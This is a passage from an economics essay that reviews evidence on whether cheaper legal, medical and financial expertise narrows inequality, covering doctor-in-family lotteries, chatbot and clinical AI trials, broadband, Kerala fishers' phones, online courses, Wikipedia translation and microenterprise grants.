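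Cheaper paperwork makes more cases worth pursuing for creditors, as it does for individuals. If suing costs a company $300 and it collects 60% of the time, only debts above $500 are worth pursuing. If AI cuts the cost to $60, the threshold falls to $100. A company with a million small debts saves money on each lawsuit, while a borrower may need to defend herself only once. Free AI could still help her a lot, since filing any answer may keep her from losing by default, but only if she opens the letter and uses the AI.

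In Massachusetts, landlords' lawyers who specialised in evictions finished cases faster than lawyers who handled fewer of them, and their cases led to tenants owing more money and more evictions being carried out (Pish, 2026, *Professional Landlord Attorneys Result in Higher Costs for Tenants and More Evictions*). The specialists' skill may not be the cause, because they were also more likely to work for corporate landlords, who may pursue evictions harder.

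Extra hours from tenants' lawyers have not always helped. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* describes an earlier trial in which lawyers spent about 11 additional hours on each case where they offered full representation, and under two hours where they gave limited help. Occupants in both groups were equally likely to keep their homes. If a couple of hours of help can achieve most of what a lawyer can in a routine case, AI has a good chance of supplying that help cheaply, and a landlord who buys a better model gains little in court.

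Landlords can still respond outside court by raising the rent. Collinson, Humphries and colleagues (2024) found in *Equilibrium Effects of Eviction Protections* that advertised rents rose by $22 to $38 a month, or $264 to $456 a year, within two years in areas of New York City where tenants gained free lawyers. About one American tenant in twenty faces an eviction case in a typical year, according to NBER's *Can Policy Interventions Reduce Evictions?* If that rate held in New York and every tenant eventually paid the higher rent, landlords would collect about $5,000 to $9,000 more a year for each tenant they took to court.

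## Medical knowledge from doctors in the family and from chatbots

The Memphis lawyers could do little for tenants once there was no fund to pay their overdue rent. Medical advice may not have this problem in countries where the state already pays for treatment. Swedes pay at most a small fee for a consultation or a prescription, so someone who learns that she needs a cheap pill can usually get it.

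Rich Swedes are healthier than poor ones even though treatment is free. In *The Roots of Health Inequality and the Value of Intrafamily Expertise*, Chen, Persson and Polyakova (2022) used national records to show that, among people alive at 55, more than 40% of those with the lowest incomes died by 80, compared with fewer than 25% of those with the highest. Among 75-year-olds, the gap in death rates between rich and poor was as wide as in the United States. About 40% of young women from the richest families had been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cervical cancer, compared with about 10% of those from the poorest.

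One possible reason is that richer people know more about health, or know someone who does. Among all Swedes, 31% died between the ages of 55 and 80. People with a doctor or nurse in the family were 5.9 percentage points less likely to die at those ages. But families with doctors may be healthier for other reasons, so Chen and colleagues looked for families in which chance decided who became a doctor.

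### A lottery for medical school places

Swedish universities admit many students by their school grades, on a scale that stopped at 20.0. Grades rose so much that between 2002 and 2010 medical schools had more applicants with a perfect 20.0 than places, and chose among them by lottery. Chen and colleagues studied 743 people with perfect grades who first applied between 2007 and 2010. The 188 who won a place at the first attempt came from families much like those of the 555 who lost.

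Applicants who lost the first lottery could apply again, and 59% of them eventually studied medicine, compared with 96% of winners. So the first lottery changed whether the family gained a doctor in only about 37 of every 100 cases. Chen and colleagues scaled up the differences between the two groups to account for this, as Caspi and Rafkin did to account for Memphis tenants who never accepted the offer of a lawyer.

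The study followed older relatives for eight years, and the future doctor was still a student for most of that time. Among relatives aged 50 or over, heart attacks fell by an estimated 40 per 1,000, from 48, and heart failure by an estimated 54, from 83. These relatives were also 32% more likely to take statins, which lower cholesterol, and 27% more likely to take blood thinners, after adjusting for their diagnoses. Among female relatives aged 10 to 25, HPV vaccination rose from 17% to 39%. Rates of diabetes and lung cancer did not change.

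Some of these effects are too large to take literally. It is hard to believe that a medical student could prevent more than 80% of her older relatives' heart attacks. Another estimate implies that 116% of young women with a future doctor in the family avoided hormonal contraceptives, which is impossible. The small sample is probably the cause. If the winners, who made up a quarter of the applicants, also had a quarter of the 1,532 older relatives, the unadjusted difference is about five heart attacks.

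Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most of their comparisons had less than an even chance of detecting a real effect. They infer that the true benefits are probably greater than their estimates. But small samples also lead to overestimates, because only unusually large differences stand out from the noise. The best evidence from the lottery is an index combining all the health measures for older relatives. It improved by clearly more than chance would explain, which suggests that having a doctor in the family does some good but doesn't show how much.

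### Doctors' relatives and lawyers' relatives

Eight years was too short to measure deaths, so Chen and colleagues also compared the relatives of doctors with the relatives of lawyers. Both professions require high grades and have similar incomes. The two groups' death rates followed the same path until about eight years after the young doctor or lawyer started university, when doctors' relatives began to die at a lower rate. After 25 years, 16% of lawyers' relatives had died. The share was 1.7 percentage points lower among doctors' relatives, a reduction of about 10%.

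Poorer relatives may have gained slightly more. Chen and colleagues split a younger group of relatives by income and followed them for 15 years. Having a doctor in the family lowered mortality by 0.8 percentage points among those with below-median incomes and by 0.5 among the rest. Because poorer people die at higher rates, these are reductions of 18.6% and 17.2%, which are nearly equal. Lifestyle-related illnesses fell by the same amount in both groups. The simple comparison of families with and without a health professional showed a larger difference, 7 points in the poorer half of the population and 4 in the richer half, but that comparison is the most open to bias.

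Chen and colleagues then calculated what would happen if everyone had the knowledge that doctors' relatives have. They used a college degree as a rough sign that someone already had it, and 7% of the poorer half and 31% of the richer half had a degree. Roughly 35% of the poorer half and 27% of the richer half died between 55 and 80, a gap of 7.6 points. If everyone who lacked the knowledge got it and became 10% less likely to die at those ages, the share dying would fall by about 3.2 points in the poorer half and 1.9 in the richer half. The gap would shrink by 18%, to 6.3 points.

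The gap shrinks by so little partly because the policy also helps the 69% of richer people who have no degree. By the same arithmetic, the gap would shrink by more than 40% if only the poorer half received the knowledge. Chen and colleagues suggest aiming such programmes at the poor for a similar reason.

They call the 18% an upper bound because it assumes the whole benefit comes from knowledge that anyone could have. Some of it might be a positional advantage, as when a doctor gets her father an early appointment and pushes someone else back in the queue. Chen and colleagues argue that queue-jumping explains little of their lottery results, since vaccines and common heart drugs are cheap and plentiful and medical students have few useful contacts. The argument is weaker for the fall in deaths, because the doctors in that comparison had decades to build contacts.

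### The Dutch lottery

The Netherlands also used lotteries to fill its medical schools, on a much larger scale. Artmann, Oosterbeek and van der Klaauw (2019), in *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?*, studied the parents of about 22,000 people who first applied between 1988 and 1999. Better grades improved an applicant's odds, so they compared applicants with similar grades who entered in the same year. Winning the first lottery raised the chance of becoming a doctor by 36 percentage points, almost the same as in Sweden.

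Doctors' parents lived longer than other parents, but the difference shrank as the comparison became fairer. The table shows the difference in the share of parents who had died by the end of 2018.

| Doctors' parents compared with | Fathers | Mothers |
|---|---|---|
| All other parents | −6.6 points | −4.3 points |
| Parents of other college graduates | −2.7 points | −1.4 points |
| Parents of other medical school applicants | −1.0 points | −0.8 points |
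| Lottery estimate of a doctor's effect | 0.0 points | +0.7 points |

The lottery also showed no reliable change in parents' health costs, hospital stays or use of medicines. After Artmann and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, the only remaining effect was that mothers of doctors were more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure. This is the opposite of the Swedish result, though the doctors might have noticed an illness that would otherwise have been missed. The published version, *Do Doctors Improve the Health Care of Their Parents?* (2022), also concluded that having a doctor to ask was not an important cause of differences in health care and mortality.

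The Dutch lottery does not rule out a reduction in parents' deaths as large as the Swedish one. For fathers, the margin of error runs from about 2.9 percentage points fewer deaths to 2.9 points more. About 17% of the fathers had died, so a 10% reduction like the one in Sweden would be 1.7 points, well inside that range. The same is true for mothers. The Dutch data do make it unlikely that a doctor in the family has very large effects on parents' survival.

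Artmann and colleagues also repeated the comparison with lawyers on their own data and found that doctors' fathers died at lower rates than lawyers' fathers from the time the children started university. A first-year student is unlikely to have that effect, and it did not appear in the lottery results, so they concluded that the comparison partly reflects differences between the families. People who choose medicine may come from families that already smoke less or see the doctor sooner. This casts doubt on the Swedish mortality estimate, although in Sweden the two groups' death rates were the same at the start.

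Chen and colleagues replied that the Dutch study compared people whose medical knowledge was too similar. More than 40% of the Dutch lottery losers who took up another subject chose one related to health, such as pharmacy, psychology or biomedical science, while Swedish losers mostly went into business, economics or engineering. This may explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it. More than half of the Dutch losers who took up another subject had no health training, so over half the benefit should still have shown up even if pharmacists and psychologists helped their parents as much as doctors do. But the Dutch study was probably too small to detect a reduction in deaths of that size.

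The Swedish 18% therefore looks more like a high upper bound than a central estimate, because its 10% reduction in deaths comes from the comparison with lawyers, which the Dutch evidence has undermined. The evidence that a doctor in the family gets relatives to take cheap preventive steps is stronger, especially for the young, whom the Dutch study didn't cover. Neither lottery provides much evidence about poor families, since few of them have a child applying to medical school.

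### What money alone did

*Wealth, Health, and Child Development* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2016) used lottery winnings to test whether poor Swedes die younger because they lack money. It drew on three Swedish lotteries, including one for holders of savings accounts that paid prizes instead of interest, which about half of all Swedes once had. The study compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Most of the 439,234 prizes were tiny, but prizes above about $70,000 made up more than 70% of the prize money.

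In the Swedish population, people with an extra million kronor, or about $140,000, were 2.8 percentage points less likely to die over the next ten years. Winning a million kronor in a lottery had no detectable effect on mortality, and Cesarini and colleagues could rule out an effect even a sixth as large as the difference in the population. They found weak evidence that winning raised mortality among players with below-median incomes, but they tested enough subgroups that this may be chance.

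The money did slightly reduce the use of drugs for anxiety and sleeplessness. Winners' children had more hospital stays in the years after a prize and may have been less likely to be obese at 18, but their school results did not change.

So money alone did not close the health gap between rich and poor Swedes, at least not within ten years. The lottery winners were about 59 on average, and a prize at that age can't undo a lifetime of smoking or hard physical work. A prize at 25 might do more. The ten-year limit also matters when comparing money with medical knowledge, because the gap in health between doctors' and lawyers' relatives only started to open after about eight years.

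Free treatment could make medical knowledge either more or less valuable. In Sweden the state pays for treatment, so patients can act on the advice they get. But a good public health system also provides advice, and a patient with a free family doctor may gain little from having a doctor in the family too. Artmann and colleagues thought their results fitted a system that gives everyone good care. The family and lottery studies all come from rich countries with universal insurance, so they can't show how much medical knowledge is worth to someone who has to pay for treatment.

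### Chatbots that knew more than their users learned

A chatbot can substitute for the doctor in the family, and about one in six American adults already asks one about health at least once a month. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well this works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots.) Three doctors wrote ten short cases, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best of five responses to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

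Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine that they were the patient. They randomly assigned the participants to use OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full cases, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, so if a third of the chatbot users named one, nearly half of the control group did.

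Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the knowledge went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full case | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right response when given the full case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

About a quarter of the relevant answers were lost before the chatbot gave any advice, often because people described only some of their symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. The models also made mistakes. When two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

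Participants also had trouble picking out the right conditions from the chatbot's suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right. Participants then listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were right, hardly better than chance. A doctor in the family would probably have told them which possibility to worry about.

All three models date from 2024 and are far behind today's, so the study is a poor guide to how often a current chatbot would fail. It is more useful for showing what needs to improve. The old models could already identify the relevant conditions in nearly every case, so more medical knowledge would have helped little. A better chatbot would ask about missing symptoms before answering and give one clear recommendation instead of a list. Newer models may well do both, but medical exam scores can't establish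 that. Bean and colleagues found that these scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models, and that AI programs playing patients did better than real people.

The trial may also understate what a chatbot can do for people who are actually ill. A participant reading about a headache may forget to mention the stiff neck, but a patient who has one probably won't. But real patients are also frightened and don't have a written summary of their symptoms.

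### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

AI can also advise the clinician instead of the patient, which avoids relying on patients to describe their symptoms well. Most patients at Penda Health's low-cost clinics around Nairobi see clinical officers, who have three years of training instead of a medical degree. Penda built AI Consult, which checks the clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. According to iAfrica, it ran on GPT-4o and marked its warnings green, yellow or red.

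The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated the visits, and OpenAI reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI had an interest in the result because it was Penda's partner in the study, its model powered the tool, and its staff were among the study's authors. Error counts are also only an indirect measure of whether patients got better.

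A second study, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patients' health. Researchers randomly gave the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days. Some of the researchers worked for Penda, but none worked for OpenAI.

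Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician didn't. Some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. But the margin of error ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial didn't show that patients did better with the tool.

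The tool did improve clinicians' notes, which reviewers were more likely to judge as recording an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Fuller notes may explain some of the drop in errors in the first study, if reviewers judged visits partly by the notes. But the tool made no clear difference to whether clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or how often they diagnosed high blood pressure.

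One reason may be that clinicians often did not fully follow good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. iAfrica reported that two patients in the first study died whose deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had acted on the tool's warnings.

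The AI cost about $0.04 per patient, so even a small benefit could be worth having. Agweyu and colleagues' best estimate was five fewer treatment failures for every 1,000 patients, which would cost about $8 for each failure avoided. But so few treatments failed in either group that it would take a larger trial to find out whether the benefit is real.

Other results suggest a limit on what better diagnosis can achieve. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 285 patients, but only 59 of those patients started treatment, with no clear difference between the trial's two groups. Agweyu and colleagues' figures don't show why. Some patients may have needed a second visit to confirm the diagnosis, while others may have been unable to afford pills they would have to take for years. An AI assistant could remind patients to come back, but those who couldn't afford the pills would need cheaper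 drugs.

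## Broadband, mobile phones, online courses and Wikipedia translation

Most trials of AI advice have lasted only a few months. Earlier technologies that made information easier to get had years to spread, so researchers could see who ended up better off. Examples include broadband in Norway, mobile phones among fishers in the Indian state of Kerala, free online university courses, and machine translation on Wikipedia. People did not have to be rich to use them, but those who already had a degree, a boat, educated parents or many fellow editors usually benefited more.

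### How Norway's broadband rollout worked as an experiment

Norway had no broadband in 2000. The government set out to bring it to the whole country at a reasonable price, but public money was limited and the country is large and thinly populated, so some municipalities got it years before others. In the average municipality, broadband reached 39% of households by 2004 and 97.5% by 2008.

These delays let researchers estimate broadband's effects using difference-in-differences, the method Reher and Sokolinski used to study Wealthfront. The broadband researchers took the change in places that got broadband early and subtracted the change over the same years in places still waiting for it. This removes the effect of anything that hit the whole country at once, such as rising share prices.

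Hvide, Meling and colleagues (2024), in *Broadband Internet and the Stock Market Investments of Individual Investors*, checked whether municipalities that got broadband early and those that got it late, 422 in all, had followed the same trends beforehand. The timing of broadband was unrelated to a municipality's earlier share ownership, incomes or education. Urban areas tended to get it sooner, but share ownership had followed very similar trends in urban and rural areas before 2000, and separate estimates for the two gave almost the same result.

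Some households that could get broadband didn't sign up for it. Going from no coverage to full coverage raised the share of households with a subscription by about 11.2 percentage points the following year. Before the rollout, 13.1% of people owned stocks or stock funds, and full coverage raised that by 0.78 points. If coverage affected investment only by getting households online, a 10-point rise in broadband use increased ownership by about 0.7 points (0.78 ÷ 11.2 × 10).

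### Small investors bought funds

The increase came from share funds, and the number of people who owned individual shares did not detectably change. By contrast, earlier studies of online trading platforms had found that people who joined them traded more without earning more. But those platforms probably attracted people who already wanted to speculate, whereas broadband reached almost everyone.

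People who already had investments also improved them. They moved money into funds and did not trade shares more often, except perhaps for the most active tenth. Hvide and colleagues estimated that using broadband raised the return these investors could expect per unit of risk by about a tenth, though the estimate depends on an assumption about how many of them signed up for broadband.

The table shows how full coverage changed the share of people who owned shares or funds, by level of education.

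| Education | Owners in 2000 | Increase | Increase relative to 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.6% | 0.61 points | 10.9% |
| Medium | 18.5% | 1.22 points | 6.6% |
| High | 23.8% | 0.60 points | 2.5% |

The least educated gained most relative to where they started, as did people with the least wealth and the lowest incomes. Hvide and colleagues call this a "democratization of finance". But the least and most educated groups each gained about 0.6 points, so the gap between them stayed at 18 points, even though the ratio fell from 4.2 to 3.9.

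The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate of 0.7 points falls to 0.5 after adjusting for changes in each municipality's population and economy. It falls to 0.3 if each municipality is also allowed its own trend, though that adjustment may remove some of the real effect. Counting each person equally, instead of each municipality, raises the estimate to 1.7 points.

Broadband also raised households' returns on their financial wealth, but its estimated effect on wealth itself was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Almost everyone had coverage within a decade, which left little time for small holdings to grow. Someone who moves $5,000 from a bank account into a fund that earns four percentage points more makes an extra $200 a year.

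### Skilled workers gained at work

Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad (2015), in *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet*, used the same rollout to study how firms' adoption of broadband affected workers. Skilled workers became more productive and did better in the labour market, while unskilled workers became less productive and did worse, so the gap between them widened. The evidence suggested that broadband helped skilled workers with tasks that require judgement and replaced unskilled workers in routine ones. For example, an engineer who can download technical drawings quickly gets more done, but a clerk who types in customers' orders may lose work when customers start ordering online.

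The same technology could therefore help less educated people as investors and hurt them as workers. For most of them, the effect on wages probably matters more. A 1% cut to a $40,000 salary costs $400 a year, twice what the investor above gains from her fund. Hvide and colleagues found no significant effect of broadband coverage on labour income, so gains for some workers may have roughly offset losses for others.

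AI might not follow this pattern. It narrowed gaps in the writing experiment that Barr described, but the participants were all college-educated professionals, so the experiment can't show whether AI would narrow gaps between skilled and unskilled workers.

### Fishers who could phone ahead

The strongest evidence that cheap information can help people who are not rich comes from Kerala. In *The Digital Provide*, Jensen (2007) studied sardine fishing along the state's northern coast, where fishers sold their catch at beach markets about 15 kilometres apart. Most markets were open only from 5 to 8 in the morning. Fishers at sea couldn't find out market prices and had time to visit only one market, so nearly all went to the nearest.

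One morning in January 1997, 11 boats reached the town of Badagara after the buyers had left, and the crews dumped their fish in the sea. At two markets within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to go home without any fish, and the price was nearly 10 rupees a kilogram. An average boat could have made up to 3,400 rupees (about $94) more by going to one of those markets.

Mobile phone companies put up towers in the coastal cities, and the signal reached 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea, where most fishing took place. Service began in one region in January 1997, a second in July 1998 and a third in May 2000. Jensen's team surveyed 300 fishing units (one or more boats that work together) every week from September 1996 to May 2001, so he could compare each region that gained phones with regions that did not yet have them, much as in Norway. While still at sea, fishers with phones called buyers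 in several markets and agreed a price before choosing where to land.

| | Before phones | After phones |
|---|---|---|
| Boats selling outside their local market | almost none | 30–40% |
| Typical variation in price between markets, as a share of the average price | 62–69% | 14% or less |
| Boats unable to sell their catch | 5–8% | none |
| Pairs of markets with a price difference larger than the cost of fuel between them | 54–60% | 3–8% |

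Prices and waste changed within weeks of phones arriving in a region, while little changed in the regions without them. This happened three times, on different dates, so the weather or a change in fishing policy is unlikely to be the cause. The size of the catch did not change.

Buyers and fishers both gained because less fish went to waste and more of it reached people who wanted it. Suppose one village has so much fish that the last boat can't sell its catch, and another has so little that people pay 10 rupees a kilogram. If that boat goes to the second village instead, its crew earns money for fish they would have thrown away. Buyers in the second village pay less, and buyers in the first lose nothing because they already had all the fish they wanted.

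On average, boats sold 23 kilograms more fish a day. The price they received fell by about 5%, and they spent more on fuel and phone calls, but their profits still rose by 133 rupees a day, or 8–9%. Shoppers inland paid almost 4% less for sardines.

Other researchers argue that fishers do not use phones the way Jensen describes, and some later fieldwork has reached different conclusions from his. These critics may well be right about fishers in other places or later years. As roads improved, for example, moving fish between markets by lorry often became cheaper, so fishers had less reason to shop around. But the critics would also have to explain why prices converged three times, each time just after phones arrived.

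### Why owning a boat mattered

Owners of the largest boats bought phones first, partly because they could afford a handset costing as much as $100, and partly because a better price is worth more on a bigger catch. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees a day in profit and boats without them gained 97, so the gap in rupees between the two groups widened. The smaller boats may still have gained nearly as much in proportion to their profits.

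Boats without phones gained because boats with phones took their fish elsewhere when the local catch was large, which left more buyers for the rest. This is unusual among the cases where expertise became easier to get, because people gained from information they never had.

The gains went mainly to people who had a share in a boat. The average person in the inland towns gained about 0.14 rupees a day from lower and steadier sardine prices, or roughly 0.6% of monthly spending. A boat's profits rose by nearly a thousand times as much, though several owners often shared them. Newcomers might have competed away some of this profit if boats had been easy to get, but the number of fishing units in the 15 markets rose only from 205 to 220 over the whole period, and the increases did not follow the arrival of phones. Jensen suggested that few people entered because boats were too expensive, fishing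 took special knowledge, and most fishers came from a few subcastes.

Phones also helped only because fishers were free to sell to anyone. In some fishing communities, a buyer lends a fisher money on condition that he always sells to that buyer. Even if that fisher learned that the price was twice as high down the coast, he would have to accept the local price. Fishers in northern Kerala told Jensen that they faced no such restrictions.

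### Who finished free university courses

Harvard, MIT and other universities began offering free online courses in 2012, and many people hoped they would open elite education to students who could not afford it. Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, examined 68 courses that Harvard and MIT ran between 2012 and 2014. The Americans who signed up tended to live in richer and better-educated neighbourhoods than the average American. Participants from better-off backgrounds were also more likely to earn a certificate.

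Both differences were larger among teenagers and young adults, for whom a free course could most easily lead to a degree or career. Teenagers with a college-educated parent had nearly twice the odds of finishing as those whose parents had not completed college.

Gaps in uptake and completion multiply. Suppose 2% of teenagers from well-off homes sign up for a free course and 10% of those finish, while only 1% of teenagers from poorer homes sign up and 5% of those finish. Then 20 in every 10,000 well-off teenagers earn a certificate, compared with 5 in every 10,000 poorer ones. A two-to-one gap at each step becomes a four-to-one gap in certificates.

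Certificates are an imperfect measure of learning, since someone may watch three lectures, learn what she needed and stop. Still, it would be surprising if the poorer students had learned more while finishing less often.

AI could address some of the reasons people drop out, by explaining a step in simpler terms or detecting that a student never learned the algebra a course requires, but it can't give a teenager with an evening job more time to study.

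### Translation on Wikipedia

Volunteers write Wikipedia in more than 300 languages, and the editions differ greatly in size. Bengali has nearly 300 million speakers, but its edition had only 80,000 articles in 2019. That January, the foundation that runs Wikipedia added Google Translate to a tool that helps editors translate articles. Google Translate drafts the translation, and an editor corrects and publishes it.

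In *The AI Democratization Paradox*, Zhu and Walker (2026) compared 90 Wikipedia language editions that gained Google Translate between January 2019 and August 2020 with 42 that did not, because Google did not yet support their languages. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change. By the end of 2020, the editions with Google Translate were publishing 119 more translated articles a month than they otherwise would have, an increase of 139%.

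Quality did not seem to suffer. Editors deleted a smaller share of translated articles than before, and each new article drew about as many readers as earlier translations had. Zhu and Walker estimate the benefit at 12.3 million extra page views over two years. This is probably far too low, because they counted only one month of views for each extra article. If the articles appeared at a steady rate, the total would be about ten times higher.

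The largest Wikipedia editions gained three to four times as much as mid-sized ones and more than ten times as much as the smallest. The pattern held whether Zhu and Walker ranked editions by active editors, readers or existing articles. It also held after they adjusted for each edition's size, so large editions pulled further ahead in relative terms as well as in numbers of articles. Translation quality did not explain the gap, since editions gained about as much in languages that Google translated badly as in those it translated well.

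A more likely explanation is that drafts were no longer scarce but editors still were. Suppose an editor can check ten drafts a month. An edition with a thousand editors can publish up to 10,000 translations a month, while one with five can publish only 50, however many drafts the software produces. Zhu and Walker don't claim to have proved that resources caused the difference, and larger editions could have gained more for other reasons, such as having editors who were already used to the tool.

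More encouragingly, translations were spread across a wider range of languages after the change. Editors also used the tool to fill a well-known gap in coverage of women, who were the subject of 37.2% of the biographies they translated, compared with only 17.7% of biographies on English Wikipedia. But the share of translations that started from an English article rose from 68% to 81%, and articles about places in sub-Saharan Africa increased by only 0.4 a month.

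Counting articles may also understate what small communities gained. Another medical article adds little to a Wikipedia edition that already covers most common diseases, but a translated article on malaria might let a Lao speaker read about the disease in her own language for the first time. Today's AI models can check drafts as well as write them, so the number of editors might matter less. But an edition would still need a few people who speak the language well enough to notice the AI's mistakes.

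### What made Kerala different

Kerala's fishers already had boats, fuel, fresh fish, and buyers an hour or two away. They mainly lacked price information, so a phone was enough. A teenager taking a free physics course may also need time, earlier maths lessons and encouragement, and a small Wikipedia edition needs editors. In Norwegian firms, broadband was most useful to workers who already had the skills to use it.

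Phones also paid off quickly. Jensen's figures imply that fishers earned back the cost of a handset in less than two months, and they could see the benefit every morning. A free course may take years to pay off, if it ever does, so it is much easier to give up.

The most important difference is that people without phones also benefited, because boats that compared prices changed the price for everyone. AI could have a similar effect in some markets. If enough drivers ask a chatbot whether a repair quote is fair, a garage with a posted price list may have to lower its prices for all customers, including those who never use AI. But a garage that quotes each customer separately can give a fair price to those who seem well informed and keep overcharging the rest. The beach markets in Kerala sold fish by open auction, which made it hard to treat people differently.

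In the Fed survey that Barr cited, AI use among American workers rises steeply with education, so it looks more like uptake of the university courses than of a tool that everyone uses equally. An uneven start need not be a sign of exclusion, though. In northern Kerala, between 60% and 75% of boats had phones when fewer than 5% of people in the wider population did, because phones were especially useful at sea. The gap in AI use may likewise shrink as AI becomes useful in more jobs.

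How much the gap in AI use matters depends on the kind of help people are missing. A driver who never uses AI might still pay less for repairs because other drivers use it. But a woman who doesn't ask about her chest pain or a debt collector's letter doesn't benefit from her neighbours asking about theirs.

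## Advice versus capital in trials with poor households and small firms

Phones raised fishers' profits in Kerala, but mainly for people who already had a share in a boat. Boat owners may have been better at business than people without boats, so we can't tell from this case whether a poor person gains more from advice or from assets. Some randomised trials come closer to answering this by giving advice to some people and money or livestock to others.

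### Consultants and cash for tailors in Accra

*Consulting and Capital Experiments with Microenterprise Tailors in Ghana* (Karlan, Knight and Udry, 2014) studied 160 tailors and seamstresses in Accra, each with five workers or fewer. A lottery gave about 40 of them a year of advice from Ernst & Young, an international consulting firm. About 40 others got 200 cedis ($133) in cash, which roughly doubled the money they had available to invest. Another group got both, and the rest got neither.

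The consultants spent about ten hours in each tailor's shop over the year. They began with record keeping and moved on to profit margins, customers and staff. At their normal rate of $75 an hour, this advice would have cost $750 per tailor, more than five times the grant.

The table compares each group with the tailors who got neither.

| Tailors received | Keeping written records, after six months | Keeping written records, after two years | Monthly income, average after the help began |
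|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | +45 points | +12 points | +1 cedi |
| Cash grant | not yet paid | +8 points | −45 cedis |
| Both | +45 points (before the grant) | +10 points | −23 cedis |

Tailors who got neither advice nor cash earned about 146 cedis a month. Only the early jump in record keeping and the fall in income among tailors who got cash alone are clearly larger than chance would explain.

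The tailors took the advice at first. After six months, 63% of those with a consultant were keeping records, but only 28% were about a year after the visits ended. At six months they earned 26 cedis a month less than the other tailors, and their incomes recovered as they went back to their old habits. Better records might have lowered their reported incomes by making them notice more of their costs, so Karlan and colleagues also visited every tailor every other day for a month to log cash in and out. The advised tailors' monthly totals were no more accurate than the others'.

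The effects of the cash followed a similar pattern. Tailors who got only the grant quickly invested about 179 cedis more than the others in the things they had said they wanted to buy. A year later the extra investment had stopped, and their monthly income was 75 cedis lower than that of tailors who got nothing.

Karlan and colleagues' explanation is that owners don't know how well they can run a larger business until they try. Advice and money let them experiment, most experiments fail, and the owners go back to what worked before. Two women who received both kinds of help had very different results. Jess had spent her business's money on caring for her sick mother and couldn't afford a $17 padlock for the wooden kiosk where she sewed, so she carried her materials home every night. She spent the grant on fabric, and her monthly profit rose from 30 to 80 cedis, less than half the average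 rise among tailors who got nothing. Sarah began making clothes to sell from her shop without waiting for orders, and her profit rose from 90 to 333 cedis.

Sarah may well have been more talented, but she also started with $1,840 of equipment and stock, compared with Jess's $510, and had no sick parent to look after. In *Hoping to Win, Expected to Lose*, the same three economists checked their explanation against 19 other experiments and found mixed support.

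The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from advice, since its margin of error allows for an income gain of up to 23%. The tailors valued more of the same advice at just about $4 an hour, so it would be worth buying only if it were as cheap as a chatbot.

### Cash grants in Sri Lanka

Grants of a similar size did much better in Sri Lanka. For *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (2008), Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff gave cash or equipment to randomly selected owners of very small firms. The study covered 408 firms, according to J-PAL's *Offering Cash and In-Kind Transfers to Grow and Sustain Microenterprises*. The extra capital earned between 4.6% and 5.3% a month after inflation, far more than the market rate of interest. At 5%, a $100 grant adds $5 a month to profits and pays for itself in 20 months.

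Returns varied widely around the average, depending on the owner's ability and the household's wealth, and firms owned by women gained nothing. Elsewhere, grants raised young people's earnings in Uganda by 41% over four years, but made no difference to small firms in a trial in Tanzania. Giving people capital is therefore not a reliable way to raise their incomes either.

The high returns in Sri Lanka suggest that a poor owner there could grow gradually without help. If a trader earns 5% a month on $20 of extra stock and reinvests all of it, she has about $36 after a year. For this reason, Innovation Growth Lab, in its entry on the study, considers it unlikely that such firms stay poor permanently for lack of capital. But someone who needs a cow can't start with a small investment in this way, because she has to buy a whole one.

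### Cows in Bangladesh

Cows are the main asset in the strongest evidence that a lack of capital can keep people poor. Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, followed about 6,000 very poor households in rural Bangladesh from 2007 to 2018. In randomly selected areas, the development organisation BRAC offered the poorest women livestock or other assets worth about $490, along with training and some help with living costs. Nine in ten chose a cow. (Dollar figures for Bangladesh allow for its lower prices.)

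Poor women in these villages mostly worked as farm labourers or maids, while richer women kept livestock and earned nearly four times as much an hour. Most households had either almost no productive assets, typically worth $15, or a great deal of land and livestock, typically worth $35,000, and hardly any were in between.

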